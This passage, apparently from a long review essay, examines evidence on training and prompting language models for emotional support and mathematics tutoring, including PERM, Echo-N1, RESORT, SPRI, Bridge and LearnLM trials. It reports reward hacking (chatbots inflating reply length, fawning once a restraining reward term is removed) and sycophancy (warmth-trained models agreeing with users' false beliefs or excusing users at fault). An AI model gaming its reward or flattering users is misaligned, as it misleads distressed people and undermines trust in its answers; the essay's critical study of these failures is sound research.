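On EmpatheticDialogues, the source of PERM's training data, people still preferred PERM for dealing with the situation (61.1%). For empathy, the split was 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The comparison could have missed a modest advantage, but a reward built on a theory of empathy should have done better on empathy than on anything else.

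The participants were also judging replies to other people's problems, so the study measured how empathetic the replies looked to an onlooker. Barrett-Lennard gave evidence that an onlooker's impression can be a poor guide to whether the recipient feels understood.

### Learning to please the judge

PERM's developers saw reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score without improving its answers, as happened with the medical chatbots. The bystander, the part of the reward that came from outside the theory, restrained the parts that came from it. With little or no weight on the bystander, the model became fawning and stopped solving the user's problem. In the ablation, removing the bystander raised the benchmark's warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1, but lowered its score for balancing emotional understanding with practical help from 13.4 to 12.5.

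In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report worse problems in training a companion chatbot. One of their reward models gave each reply a single number and picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on their test set. But it favored long replies, and during training the chatbot's answers soon grew until they hit the maximum length. Another reward model, which compared each reply with a reference answer, scored lower on the same test (93.3%) but was much more reliable in training. A reward model's accuracy on fixed examples is therefore weak evidence that it will stay reliable when a chatbot is trained to maximize its score.

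The researchers had similar trouble with rewards for sounding human. A judge given each reply without the conversation scored natural-sounding nonsense highly. When the researchers asked leading commercial models whether a person or a machine had written a reply, accuracy ranged from 42% to 51%, no better than chance.

PERM's expression score depends partly on the same judgement, made by a smaller commercial model without a reference answer. It has two defences, the bystander and a penalty for very long replies. In *Echo-N1*, comparing replies with a reference answer and giving all-or-nothing rewards both delayed the hacking, but neither stopped it completely.

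### What warmth does to accuracy

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on ordinary chatbot replies that another model had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then tested the models with questions that had checkable answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

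The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. It is an especially bad fault in a chatbot for people in distress, who are the most likely to say they are sad.

Unlike most work on empathy training, this study has a well-matched control. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the damage. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly missed the damage. Wang, Ma and colleagues found only small changes when they checked RLVER for side effects on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, but such tests could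 easily miss this kind of damage.

PERM might avoid this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for rewrites that stayed accurate, but they never scored the models' own answers for accuracy during training. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. PERM's bystander does give marks for accuracy, but they carry little weight. On the scale used above, losing all 20 accuracy marks would lower a reply's reward by only 0.10, while raising two of its empathy marks from 4 to 5, with the third still at 4, would add 0.12.

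Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report no tests of factual accuracy or sycophancy. They cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but only as one of several studies showing that models give poor emotional support. Testing PERM and the model trained with the general-purpose reward on the preprint's questions would have shown whether the bystander is enough to preserve accuracy and prevent sycophancy.

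The results from RLVER's environment suggest that the danger comes from what the simulated users want. About a quarter of them (24.6%) privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues varied this share and tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that half of them were. The untrained model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, that figure rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for an honest answer reduced it little or not at all.

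When training included no validation-seekers, the model's level of flattery didn't change, so rewarding empathy doesn't have to produce flattery. EQ-Bench 3 didn't detect the shift that occurred when they were included, so a good score on it, like PERM's, can't rule flattery out.

PERM's reception rubric has a similar risk. Under it, the judge considers what the user really wanted, and the first example given is validation. Barrett-Lennard defined reception as the awareness of being understood, and a person can feel understood by someone who tells them they were wrong. PERM instead rewards replies that make the user feel better, which is easier to do by agreeing with them. Following the theory more closely here might have made the reward safer.

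## Psychologists' written principles against principles a model writes itself

Researchers studying another kind of emotional support put principles written by psychologists into a model's prompt and tested them against principles the model wrote itself. This test comes closer to the comparison that PERM lacked, between a theory and equally detailed instructions that don't use it.

### Changing how someone sees a situation

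The principles concern cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how you interpret a situation to change how you feel about it. Appraisal theorists hold that emotions depend on how people evaluate events. If so, a helper who changes someone's evaluation should change the emotion too. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people going through a breakup. Andy blames himself and feels guilty, while Betty blames her partner and feels angry. A friend might remind Andy that a relationship takes effort from both people, and suggest to Betty that this is a chance to reflect and grow.

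To get models to do this, the researchers built RESORT, a set of six principles for use in prompts. An earlier review had identified 47 dimensions along which people appraise events. The researchers chose six that apply to many situations, and psychologists wrote a principle for each.

| Appraisal | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for the situation | Reassure people who blame themselves for things they didn't cause, and kindly but objectively prompt people who are at fault to consider their part |
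| Ability to deal with the problem | Help them split it into manageable steps, such as a to-do list, and turn to friends or family if it feels overwhelming |
| Need to keep attending to it | Ask whether it deserves their attention and, if not, point them to something easier |
| Ability to cope emotionally | Help them identify what upsets them, reduce the feeling and avoid triggers |
| Control over the situation | Judge whether they can control it, then suggest facing it, getting help or taking a break |
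| Fit with their values | Respect their values but encourage them to consider other people's perspectives |

Unlike EmoLLM's template, these principles tell the model how to reply. The model can write a reply under a single principle, or it can revise the same reply over six rounds, under one principle after another.

### How psychologists rated the replies

Four raters with master's or doctoral degrees in psychology scored replies to Reddit posts about anxiety, anger, parenting and Covid-19. When the prompt only asked GPT-4 Turbo to help the person reappraise the situation, its replies averaged 3.88 out of 10 for adherence to the principles and 3.31 out of 5 for empathy. Adding a single principle to the prompt raised these averages to 7.31 and 3.81. Mistral 7B, a small open model, improved from 4.36 to 6.50 on adherence and from 2.86 to 3.43 on empathy. Llama 2 13B also improved on adherence,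 but its empathy score fell from 3.88 to 3.75 with one principle and rose to 4.12 only after six rounds.

The adherence score is circular because the rating form contained almost the same text as the model's instructions. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues describe it as a direct test of instruction-following. A doctoral student in psychology wrote replies to show how a helper should use the strategies, and these averaged 5.79 for adherence, lower than any of the three models scored with one principle.

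A sample rating form shows how a reply can score well just by addressing the principle. A parent asked whether to tell the other children at a day camp about their son's Asperger's. The reply would be scored on the responsibility principle, so it told the parent that they hadn't expressed any feeling of responsibility and didn't need to reassess it. The rater gave it 10 out of 10, noting that it "addressed the standards regardless", even though the guidance warned raters that following a principle is of little use if the reply doesn't suit the post.

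The empathy gains are more informative, since the principles hardly mention empathy. But length may explain some of them, because people tend to prefer longer replies and the guided replies were longer. Mistral's grew from about 90 tokens to about 130 with one principle and 256 after six rounds. Each average also rests on only seven or eight replies, since the raters saw 184 model replies spread over 24 combinations of model and prompt.

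The same ratings offer a small test of EmoLLM's central step, included in only some versions, in which the model writes out the person's appraisals before it replies. When this step was added to the six rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's empathy score rose from 3.88 to 4.25, but Llama 2's fell from 4.12 to 3.25 and Mistral's from 3.71 to 3.14. The ratings give no sign that the step reliably helps, though the samples are too small to establish that it does harm.

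### Principles for one message at a time

Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, asked whether psychologists need to write the principles at all. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads a message and drafts principles for replying to it. Its prompt includes one of RESORT's principles as an example.
2. A second model, the critic, scores the draft from 1 to 5 for usefulness and explains the score.
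3. The first model revises its principles until they score at least 4 or it reaches a limit of four rounds.
4. The model writes a reply that follows the principles.
5. The critic scores how well the reply follows them, and the model revises the reply in the same way.

The advantage of having a model write its own principles is that they can fit the person. One Reddit user had lost all their friends during the pandemic, had no contact with their family and felt that their therapist kept repeating himself. The psychologists' principle for this case recommends a to-do list and support from friends and family, which this user didn't have. Llama 3.1 70B instead wrote principles about acknowledging the pandemic's lasting effects and looking for a new therapist or a support group.

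For the main test, the researchers gave 30 of the Reddit posts to four models. GPT-4 scored the replies for adherence to the psychologists' principles (out of 10) and for empathy (out of 5). The psychologists' principles went through the six-round procedure, which took about as many model calls as SPRI's average of between four and six per reply.

| Model | Adherence: plain prompt | Adherence: own principles | Adherence: psychologists' principles | Empathy: plain prompt | Empathy: own principles | Empathy: psychologists' principles |
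|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 | 8.00 | 8.67 | 4.50 | 4.73 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.77 | 8.17 | 8.53 | 4.43 | 4.77 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.10 | 7.90 | 8.33 | 3.90 | 4.47 | 4.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 | 8.03 | 8.17 | 4.50 | 4.77 | 4.07 |

### Two measures, two winners

The psychologists' principles score highest on adherence with every model. This result was almost guaranteed, because the judge checked replies against a document that was fully used only in writing the replies based on those principles.

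Three of the four models scored higher on empathy with their own principles than with the psychologists'. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, where the psychologists' principles led by 0.07, a total of two rating points across all 30 posts. The psychologists' principles averaged 4.34 across the four models, compared with 4.33 for the plain prompt, so they added almost nothing to empathy. With Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral they scored lower than the plain prompt, although neither drop was statistically significant.

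Zhan, Azmat and colleagues conclude that principles from SPRI perform on par with the psychologists'. That is a fair summary of the two measures together, but the psychologists' principles do better on adherence and the model's own do better on empathy, so a developer who looked at only one measure would choose differently depending on which one it was. Suppose someone has shouted at a friend and feels blameless. Under the responsibility principle, the model should prompt them to consider their own part. A reply that does this well might score high on adherence but only modestly on empathy, while a reply that only sympathises might do the reverse.

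Neither measure shows whether a reply achieves the purpose of reappraisal. Using the adherence score assumes that the principles are good, and as Zhan, Zheng and colleagues point out, a very empathic reply may contain little reappraisal. Neither project measured a theory-neutral outcome, such as whether the people who wrote the posts came to see their situation differently or felt better a week later.

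GPT-4's judgments in the RESORT study may also be unreliable, because GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists less than they agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the psychologists agreed with each other at 0.40 on empathy, and GPT-4 agreed with them at 0.31. On adherence, the figures were 0.45 and 0.21.

GPT-4's ratings and the psychologists' sometimes differed on whether a principle helped. For GPT-4 Turbo's replies, a single principle raised the psychologists' empathy rating by 0.50 points but lowered GPT-4's from 3.94 to 3.45. For Mistral's replies, the psychologists' rating rose by 0.57 while GPT-4's fell from 3.85 to 3.57. The comparison is rough because the psychologists rated only a small sample, while GPT-4 rated every reply. Still, the poor empathy scores of the psychologists' principles in SPRI may partly reflect how GPT-4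 rates empathy, and human raters might have ranked the two sets of principles differently.

### What the psychologists' example contributed

SPRI's prompt included one principle from RESORT as an example, so the models did not write their principles entirely on their own. Removing that example cut the method's average lead over the plain prompt on adherence from 0.45 points to 0.12. The lead was just as small when six examples on unrelated subjects replaced the RESORT principle, so the benefit came from the example's content rather than its format.

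This is evidence that the psychologists' text influenced the replies, but the influence shows up mainly on the score that uses their text as its standard. Removing the example reduced the lead on empathy only from 0.35 points to 0.28.

Poorly chosen principles can make a model perform much worse. In another ablation, the researchers skipped the drafting stage and gave the models generic principles on subjects such as greeting a client from Saudi Arabia or sex education in schools. GPT-4o-mini's adherence score fell to 2.13 and its empathy score to 1.53, far below its scores with the plain prompt. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher, at 6.47 and 3.67. The content of the principles clearly matters here, whereas in the maze study shuffled records worked as well as correct ones.

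Relevance is a much weaker requirement than a basis in appraisal theory, though. A thoughtful person with no training in psychology could write relevant principles, but neither project tested principles written by such a person. The version of SPRI with no example comes closest to that test, and it keeps most of the empathy gain. Even that version may draw on psychology, because the model has read so much of it.

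Extra computation alone doesn't explain SPRI's results. When the models revised their replies six times without principles, both average scores were lower than with the plain prompt. But those revisions also lacked SPRI's critic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing principles from the effect of outside feedback.

SPRI also works on tasks unrelated to emotional support. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer general questions under principles it had written for each one, then fine-tuned six smaller models on the answers. All six scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, than when they were trained on answers written without principles. However, one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, scored at most 58.0% after fine-tuning, down from 66.1% before. The gains suggest that thinking through what a particular message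 needs is useful in general, with or without a theory of emotion.

### Skills drawn from transcripts

Developers can also derive guidance from records of conversations. The main dataset for this is ESConv, introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). It is based on Clara Hill's helping-skills theory, which divides helping into three stages: exploring the problem, gaining insight into it and taking action.

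The researchers replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's feelings is difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers. RESORT asks models to do much the same thing that they left out. They also dropped Hill's skill of "challenging", or pointing out a person's contradictions and irrational beliefs. Their final list has seven strategies and a category for everything else:

- asking questions
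- restating what the person said
- reflecting their feelings
- disclosing similar experiences
- reassuring them
- making suggestions
- giving information

Online workers took a tutorial on the stages and strategies, which only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Those who passed chose a strategy before writing each message to a person seeking help. *ESCoT* (2024) later added six more of Hill's skills to the list, such as summarising and setting homework, on the advice of counsellors.

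Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *ESC-Skills*, took a more empirical approach by having Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, label 910 successful and 196 failed ESConv conversations. For each supportive message, the model recorded the person's emotional state beforehand, the type of support (17 types in all) and how the person changed afterwards. From 258 recurring pairs of state and action, it wrote 27 skills, each with advice on when to use it and what to avoid.

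These records, unlike a list of strategies, can show that the same action helps one person and harms another. Reframing, the action closest to reappraisal, led to improvement in only 47.6% of the clear-cut cases where the person was highly defensive, and it sometimes made them more agitated. Gentle challenge did little better with defensive people (57.1%), but it was followed by improvement in all 23 cases with indecisive people.

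The perfect record is weak evidence, because about 95% of all clear-cut changes in the data were improvements, and a run of 23 improvements would happen by chance roughly one time in three. The failures with defensive people are more notable, and they support the decision to keep inexperienced helpers away from insight and challenge.

Claude Opus then studied 500 simulated conversations and used them to rewrite some skills and propose new ones. The researchers kept a change only if it passed a test with difficult simulated users, which left 34 skills. The final evaluation used 100 other simulated users, whose emotion scores ran from 0 to 100.

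| Skills added to Qwen3.6-Plus's prompt | Average final score | Conversations reaching 100 | Conversations ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 13 | 14 |
| Written by people from counselling principles | 62.2 | 15 | 19 |
| Written by a model in one pass | 64.9 | 12 | 16 |
| Drawn from transcripts, unrefined | 61.1 | 15 | 19 |
| Drawn from transcripts, refined | 72.1 | 31 | 12 |

Zhu and colleagues report that their skills outperform human-written ones, but this is true only after refinement. Before refinement, the transcript skills scored slightly below the human-written ones, and both did worse than no added skills. The improvement therefore came from the refinement, which the human-written skills never received. A matched control would put the human-written skills through the same 500 conversations and tests.

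Every version, including the one with no added skills, had ESConv's strategies in its prompt, so the results can't show how well a model does without Hill's theory.

Some of the refined skills' success may come from the simulator, because the refinement and the evaluation used the same kind of simulated user. RLVER's large gains with its own simulated users mostly disappeared on another benchmark. Stronger models also gained little, with GPT-5.4 rising from 56.9 to 57.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.2 to 61.8. Human raters slightly preferred Qwen's replies with the refined skills, by 4.22 to 4.11 out of 5, but they didn't rate replies based on the human-written skills.

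One of the refined skills covers when to stop reflecting feelings and start giving advice. In one ESConv conversation, a person returning to work after two years asks whether they should take "baby steps". With no added skills or with the human-written ones, Qwen replies that their nervousness makes sense. With the refined skills, it suggests updating their résumé or spending ten minutes on a job board. This is the move into Hill's action stage. The refined skills came from transcripts and simulations, but the supporters in the ESConv transcripts had learned Hill's theory in a tutorial.

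## Expert teachers' decision steps in tutoring

Appraisal theory and the Empathy Cycle came from psychologists. Developers can also get a theory by asking people who are good at a job how they decide what to do. Mathematics tutoring is a good place to evaluate this approach, because researchers can test students afterwards and don't have to rely on judges' opinions of the replies.

### Three decisions from four teachers

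Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for finding out how experts think as they work. Researchers watch experts handle real cases, or ask them what they noticed and why they acted as they did. They turn what they learn into something a novice can follow, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. These methods have been used to study expertise in education, medicine and law.

In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used cognitive task analysis to build Bridge, a framework for responding to children's mistakes in mathematics. They worked with four teachers who each had at least six years' experience. Two rewrote tutors' replies from real online sessions to make them more useful and caring. In regular meetings over several months, the researchers asked these two what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why.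 The other two then checked that they could apply the framework to new conversations.

The answers to those questions became three decisions. The teacher first infers the error, choosing from options such as a guess, a misread question, a careless slip or an idea that is nearly right. The teacher then chooses a strategy, such as explaining a concept, giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and finally decides on the intention behind it. Bridge treats strategy and intention as separate decisions because the same question might be meant to hint at a mistake or to find out what the student was thinking.

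In one of the conversations, the tutor asks for 15 − 6, and the child answers, "it is 11?" Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest the error could be a guess, because the child sounds unsure. An expert teacher replied that the answer was almost right and showed the child how to check it by counting down six numbers from 15: 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9. In Bridge's terms, the strategy could be "provide a strategy" and the intention "help the student understand the lesson topic or solution strategy". If the teacher had thought the child had just miscounted, a small correction might have been enough.

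Bridge's error categories describe how well a student understands, but they don't identify the faulty method behind an error. In the example, a child can get 11 for 15 − 6 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, which turns 5 − 6 into 6 − 5 = 1 and leaves the ten unchanged. That child isn't guessing, and will make the same mistake with 24 − 8. The categories are deliberately general because the framework is meant to help tutors who may not be experts in mathematics.

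### Good decisions, random decisions and none

The full dataset contains 700 conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, mostly at schools serving low-income families. Expert teachers labelled each one with the three decisions and wrote a reply. The researchers then had three models, all now long superseded, write replies to conversations from the test portion under four conditions:

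- with no decisions in the prompt
- with the expert teacher's decisions
- with decisions the model had made itself from the same lists
- with decisions picked at random

GPT-4's replies to the subtraction mistake give an idea of the differences:

| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Tells the child that 11 is correct and praises them |
| Expert teacher's | Splits 15 into 10 and 5, takes 6 from 10, adds back the 5 and gives the answer, 9 |
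| Its own | Asks whether the child is sure and suggests trying again |
| Random | Gives the correct answer, 9 |

Teachers recruited online compared each new reply with the inexperienced tutor's original, without knowing the source of either. They rated which one they would rather send, from −2 (strongly prefer the original) to 2 (strongly prefer the new reply). Replies written by the expert teachers scored 1.26.

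| Model | No decisions | Expert's decisions | Its own decisions | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Each score rests on 40 conversations rated by three teachers, not on all 700. Differences of about 0.1 could easily be chance.

With the expert's decisions, GPT-4 closed more than half of its gap to the human experts. But the prompt contained both Bridge's categories and an experienced teacher's judgement about the particular child, so this comparison doesn't show how much the categories would help a chatbot working without a teacher.

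When the model makes the decisions itself, it uses the same categories without the teacher's judgement. GPT-4 did about as well this way as with the expert's decisions, so its improvement didn't depend on having a person diagnose each mistake. But unlike in the condition with no decisions, GPT-4 had to pick an error, a strategy and an intention, and give reasons, before writing its reply. The improvement might have come from considering the child's mistake first, whatever categories it used.

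Few projects test random decisions, though the comparison is unusually informative. A prompt with random decisions has the same form and vocabulary as one with the expert's decisions, but its content doesn't fit the child. GPT-4 scored lower with random decisions than with none. If the categories helped only by making the prompt longer or by reminding the model to think like a teacher, random decisions should have helped too. The content therefore had to suit the case, unlike in the maze study.

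Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the loss from random decisions as 97% in their abstract and 67% in their introduction. In their results table, GPT-4's preference score falls from 0.95 to 0.32, a loss of 0.63 points, or 66%. Part of that loss is probably harm from bad instructions. When decisions are picked at random, the model can be instructed to affirm a correct answer when the child has given a wrong one, and if it follows that instruction it will write a poor reply. The 0.41-point gain over no decisions is therefore a better estimate of how much good decisions help.

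The random condition also can't show that Bridge's three decisions are the right ones. That would require a matched control, which the experiment didn't include, with decisions that fit the child but come from an ordinary list such as "what went wrong", "what to say" and "what tone to use".

### The same steps in different models

Making its own decisions raised Llama-2's preference score by 0.42 points, almost as much as GPT-4's gain of 0.48. GPT-3.5's score fell by 0.11, although a drop that small could be chance. The researchers attribute GPT-3.5's result to poor choices, since it overwhelmingly chose to correct the student's mistake directly. The expert teachers varied their approach much more than any of the models. GPT-3.5's score rose when it received the expert's decisions, so it could use good decisions even though it couldn't make them itself.

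Llama-2, by contrast, did much better with its own decisions than with the expert's, perhaps because it chose strategies it could carry out. The researchers report that the expert's decisions significantly improved the overall score, an average of four ratings, for all three models. But their table shows Llama-2's score falling slightly, from 0.53 to 0.49, because its replies sounded less caring and less human.

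A developer can't assume that a framework that works with one model will work with another. The same is true of prompts that give a model a doctor's reasoning steps.

### Teachers' own account against a model's

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". If so, an interview will miss some of what makes an expert good. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with Bridge's data in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations, each with the novice tutor's reply and the expert teacher's. They asked the model to infer the experts' thinking and write it as a series of steps.

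The model's account has eight steps. The tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the student's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks that the student understands, and ends with positive reinforcement.

The researchers then recruited American adults who had never taught or tutored mathematics. Everyone saw three sample conversations with expert replies, and most also received one of four sets of guidance. Each person then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

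| Guidance | Novices | Gap to experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Bridge's three decisions | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's account, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's account from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's account from the conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the eight-step account finished 0.52 points closer to the experts than those who used Bridge. Their remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data are too imprecise to show that they equalled the experts. Bridge's benefit is uncertain because, in a second analysis that controlled for age, education and other differences, novices who used it did 0.37 points better than those with no guidance, a difference that could be due to chance.

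Almost all of the eight-step account's advantage over Bridge was in caring, where the gap was 0.82 points smaller. The difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant. Cho and colleagues think the step about acknowledging effort explains much of the advantage in caring, because it is prominent and easy to follow. Bridge lists encouragement as one of many options. About 60% of replies in the eight-step group opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose account the model wrote without conversations.

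This fits Polanyi's idea quite well. Several of the expert teachers' sample replies in the Bridge paper begin with "Great try!", yet the teachers didn't make encouragement a separate step. They may encourage students so habitually that it didn't seem like a decision. But a habit that shows up in transcripts isn't necessarily what makes someone a good teacher. In a later field trial of Bridge, the researchers classed "That's a good try!" as a low-quality strategy because it says nothing specific about the student's attempt.

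The two accounts were also written differently, which could explain much of the difference in their results, so the comparison isn't purely between what experts can say and what they do. Bridge's lists were designed for labelling decisions, and the novices received them without explanations of each option. The model's account gave instructions, with a sentence or two on how to follow each one. When the researchers limited the model to three steps, its account did no better than Bridge, even though the model had read the same conversations.

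Bias in the judge is a smaller worry. GPT-4o wrote the account and scored the replies, but Grok 4 Fast, a model from a different company, gave similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 replies, and their overall ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 (0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness).

### What an interview adds

The model's account did about as well as Bridge even when the model had seen no conversations, which is a bigger problem for theories drawn from interviews. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, Bridge raised their quality by 0.47 points out of 10 over no guidance, and the account written without conversations raised it by 0.43. Months of work with teachers thus produced guidance about as good as what a model could write from one prompt. GPT-4o couldn't have copied Bridge, because its training data ended about two weeks before the paper appeared, but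 it had presumably read a great deal of other advice about teaching.

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.72 points higher when it read the conversations than when it had no guidance. Six general tips from a college's tutor-training page, such as "Show you care", did about as well overall. The tips produced more caring replies, but replies based on the conversations were 0.40 points more useful. Tips for teaching writing did worse overall. As with the principles that models write for themselves, guidance doesn't have to come from a formal study of experts, as long as it is relevant to the task.

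Interviews may still be worthwhile when the model is weak or knows little about the field. When the researchers repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, replies were better with Bridge than with any account the model wrote. An interview can also record why a teacher chose a strategy, which a transcript doesn't show. Neither experiment tested whether the model's account matches what the teachers were thinking, and an account can be wrong about that and still help a novice write good replies.

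### From better replies to better learning

A reply that teachers prefer may not teach a child anything. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) recommends testing separately whether a teaching method changes the help students receive and whether that change improves learning. A trial based on Bridge tested both.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built Bridge into a tool for human tutors. A tutor who wants help with a student's mistake presses a button and gets three suggested replies, which the tutor can edit, regenerate or replace with replies based on other strategies. The researchers randomly gave some tutors access to the tool and followed 783 tutors and 1,013 students for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The students were in grades three to six and had scored below grade level.

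Students passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions with the tool and 62% without it. For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool were asking students to explain their thinking more often, by about 10%, while tutors without it gave generic encouragement about 10% more often. The tool cost roughly $20 per tutor per year.

This is real evidence of learning, but it covers only the lesson just taught. Students' scores on an end-of-year mathematics test, the outcome the researchers had originally registered, didn't improve significantly. Most students had little exposure to the tool because they moved between tutors with and without it, and the trial was too short to expect much. The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool might add a very small gain of 0.024 standard deviations.

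The trial also can't show that the expert teachers' decisions were responsible for the results. The other tutors had no AI help, so suggestions from a model without Bridge might have worked just as well. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues say they measured the effect of offering the whole tool, not of any particular strategy.

### Models trained to teach

Google trained LearnLM, a version of Gemini fine-tuned for tutoring conversations, on examples of good teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a test of LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When students got a question wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or LearnLM with a person approving or editing each message.

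Students corrected their mistake immediately 93.0% of the time after chatting with LearnLM, 91.2% after chatting with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. The more important measure was whether they correctly answered the first question on the next topic, without help. They did so 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over hints is very likely real, but its advantage over human tutors is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

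The trial didn't compare LearnLM with ordinary Gemini. LearnLM's prompt included an instruction to ask Socratic questions, which lead students towards an answer without giving it, and the misconception behind each wrong answer. An untuned model with the same prompt and human supervisors might have done equally well, so the trial doesn't show whether training on teaching principles made a difference.

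That comparison is needed because even a chatbot with no special design can help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without it, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Other studies have found that plain chatbots reduce learning when students simply ask for answers.

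In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found that AI tutors and expert human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that speed could matter as well as teaching method.

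### Diagnosing the mistake or making the student fix it

The first step in Bridge is to work out what kind of error a student has made. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether feedback on a learner's particular error helps them learn. They taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fencing. After each attempt, the learners received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer, a general explanation, that explanation plus a model's account of their own error, or a conversation in which they answered the same model's questions until they found the answer.

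Explaining the learner's own error had no detectable benefit over giving the general explanation. Neither explanation reliably beat just showing the correct answer. People who had the Socratic conversation scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on test questions similar to the practice ones. The researchers had predicted that the conversation wouldn't help, which makes the result more convincing.

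This counts against judging a tutor by how well its replies fit the error. The learners here benefited from correcting the mistake themselves, though replies that fit the error may look better to a teacher. Children might respond differently from adults. The Socratic sessions also took nearly twice as long, so the gain might have come from extra practice rather than the questioning. A group that spent the same time on more problems would have tested that.

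Teachers can also build their expertise into a tool without writing it down as a theory. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would best help their own classes. The tools improved results on supervised exams in a trial with 7,200 students. As with Tutor CoPilot, this is evidence for the tools as a whole, not for any one idea about teaching.

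*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld et al., 2026) pooled 37 studies of generative AI in mathematics teaching and found an average benefit of 0.52 standard deviations. The paper suggests that the learning theory behind a tool might affect how well it works, but its strongest evidence is for practical differences. Benefits were larger when AI supplemented a teacher, when students used it for longer, and when they worked in group, teacher-led or tutoring settings rather than individually.

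### Students who don't follow the script

Any series of teaching steps depends on the student's cooperation. When Bridge's teachers wrote their replies, they could also make up the child's next message, and in the published examples the imagined child always cooperates. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,490 conversations from tutoring benchmarks and real use, and found that real students often ignored a chatbot's guiding questions and steered the conversation towards what they wanted. The paper doesn't treat this as always bad, since the student may have a different goal from the one the chatbot assumes.

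LearnLM's supervisors ran into the same problem. Their most common reason for editing its messages, at 44% of edits, was to change the pace so that students didn't get exasperated. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to move on while the model kept prompting them to explain it.

Students' most important choice may be whether to use the tutor at all. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Students used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. It raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what students gain from Khan Academy's practice exercises without generative AI. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.32 standard deviations.

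## Doctors' reasoning styles and intuitive versus analytic thought

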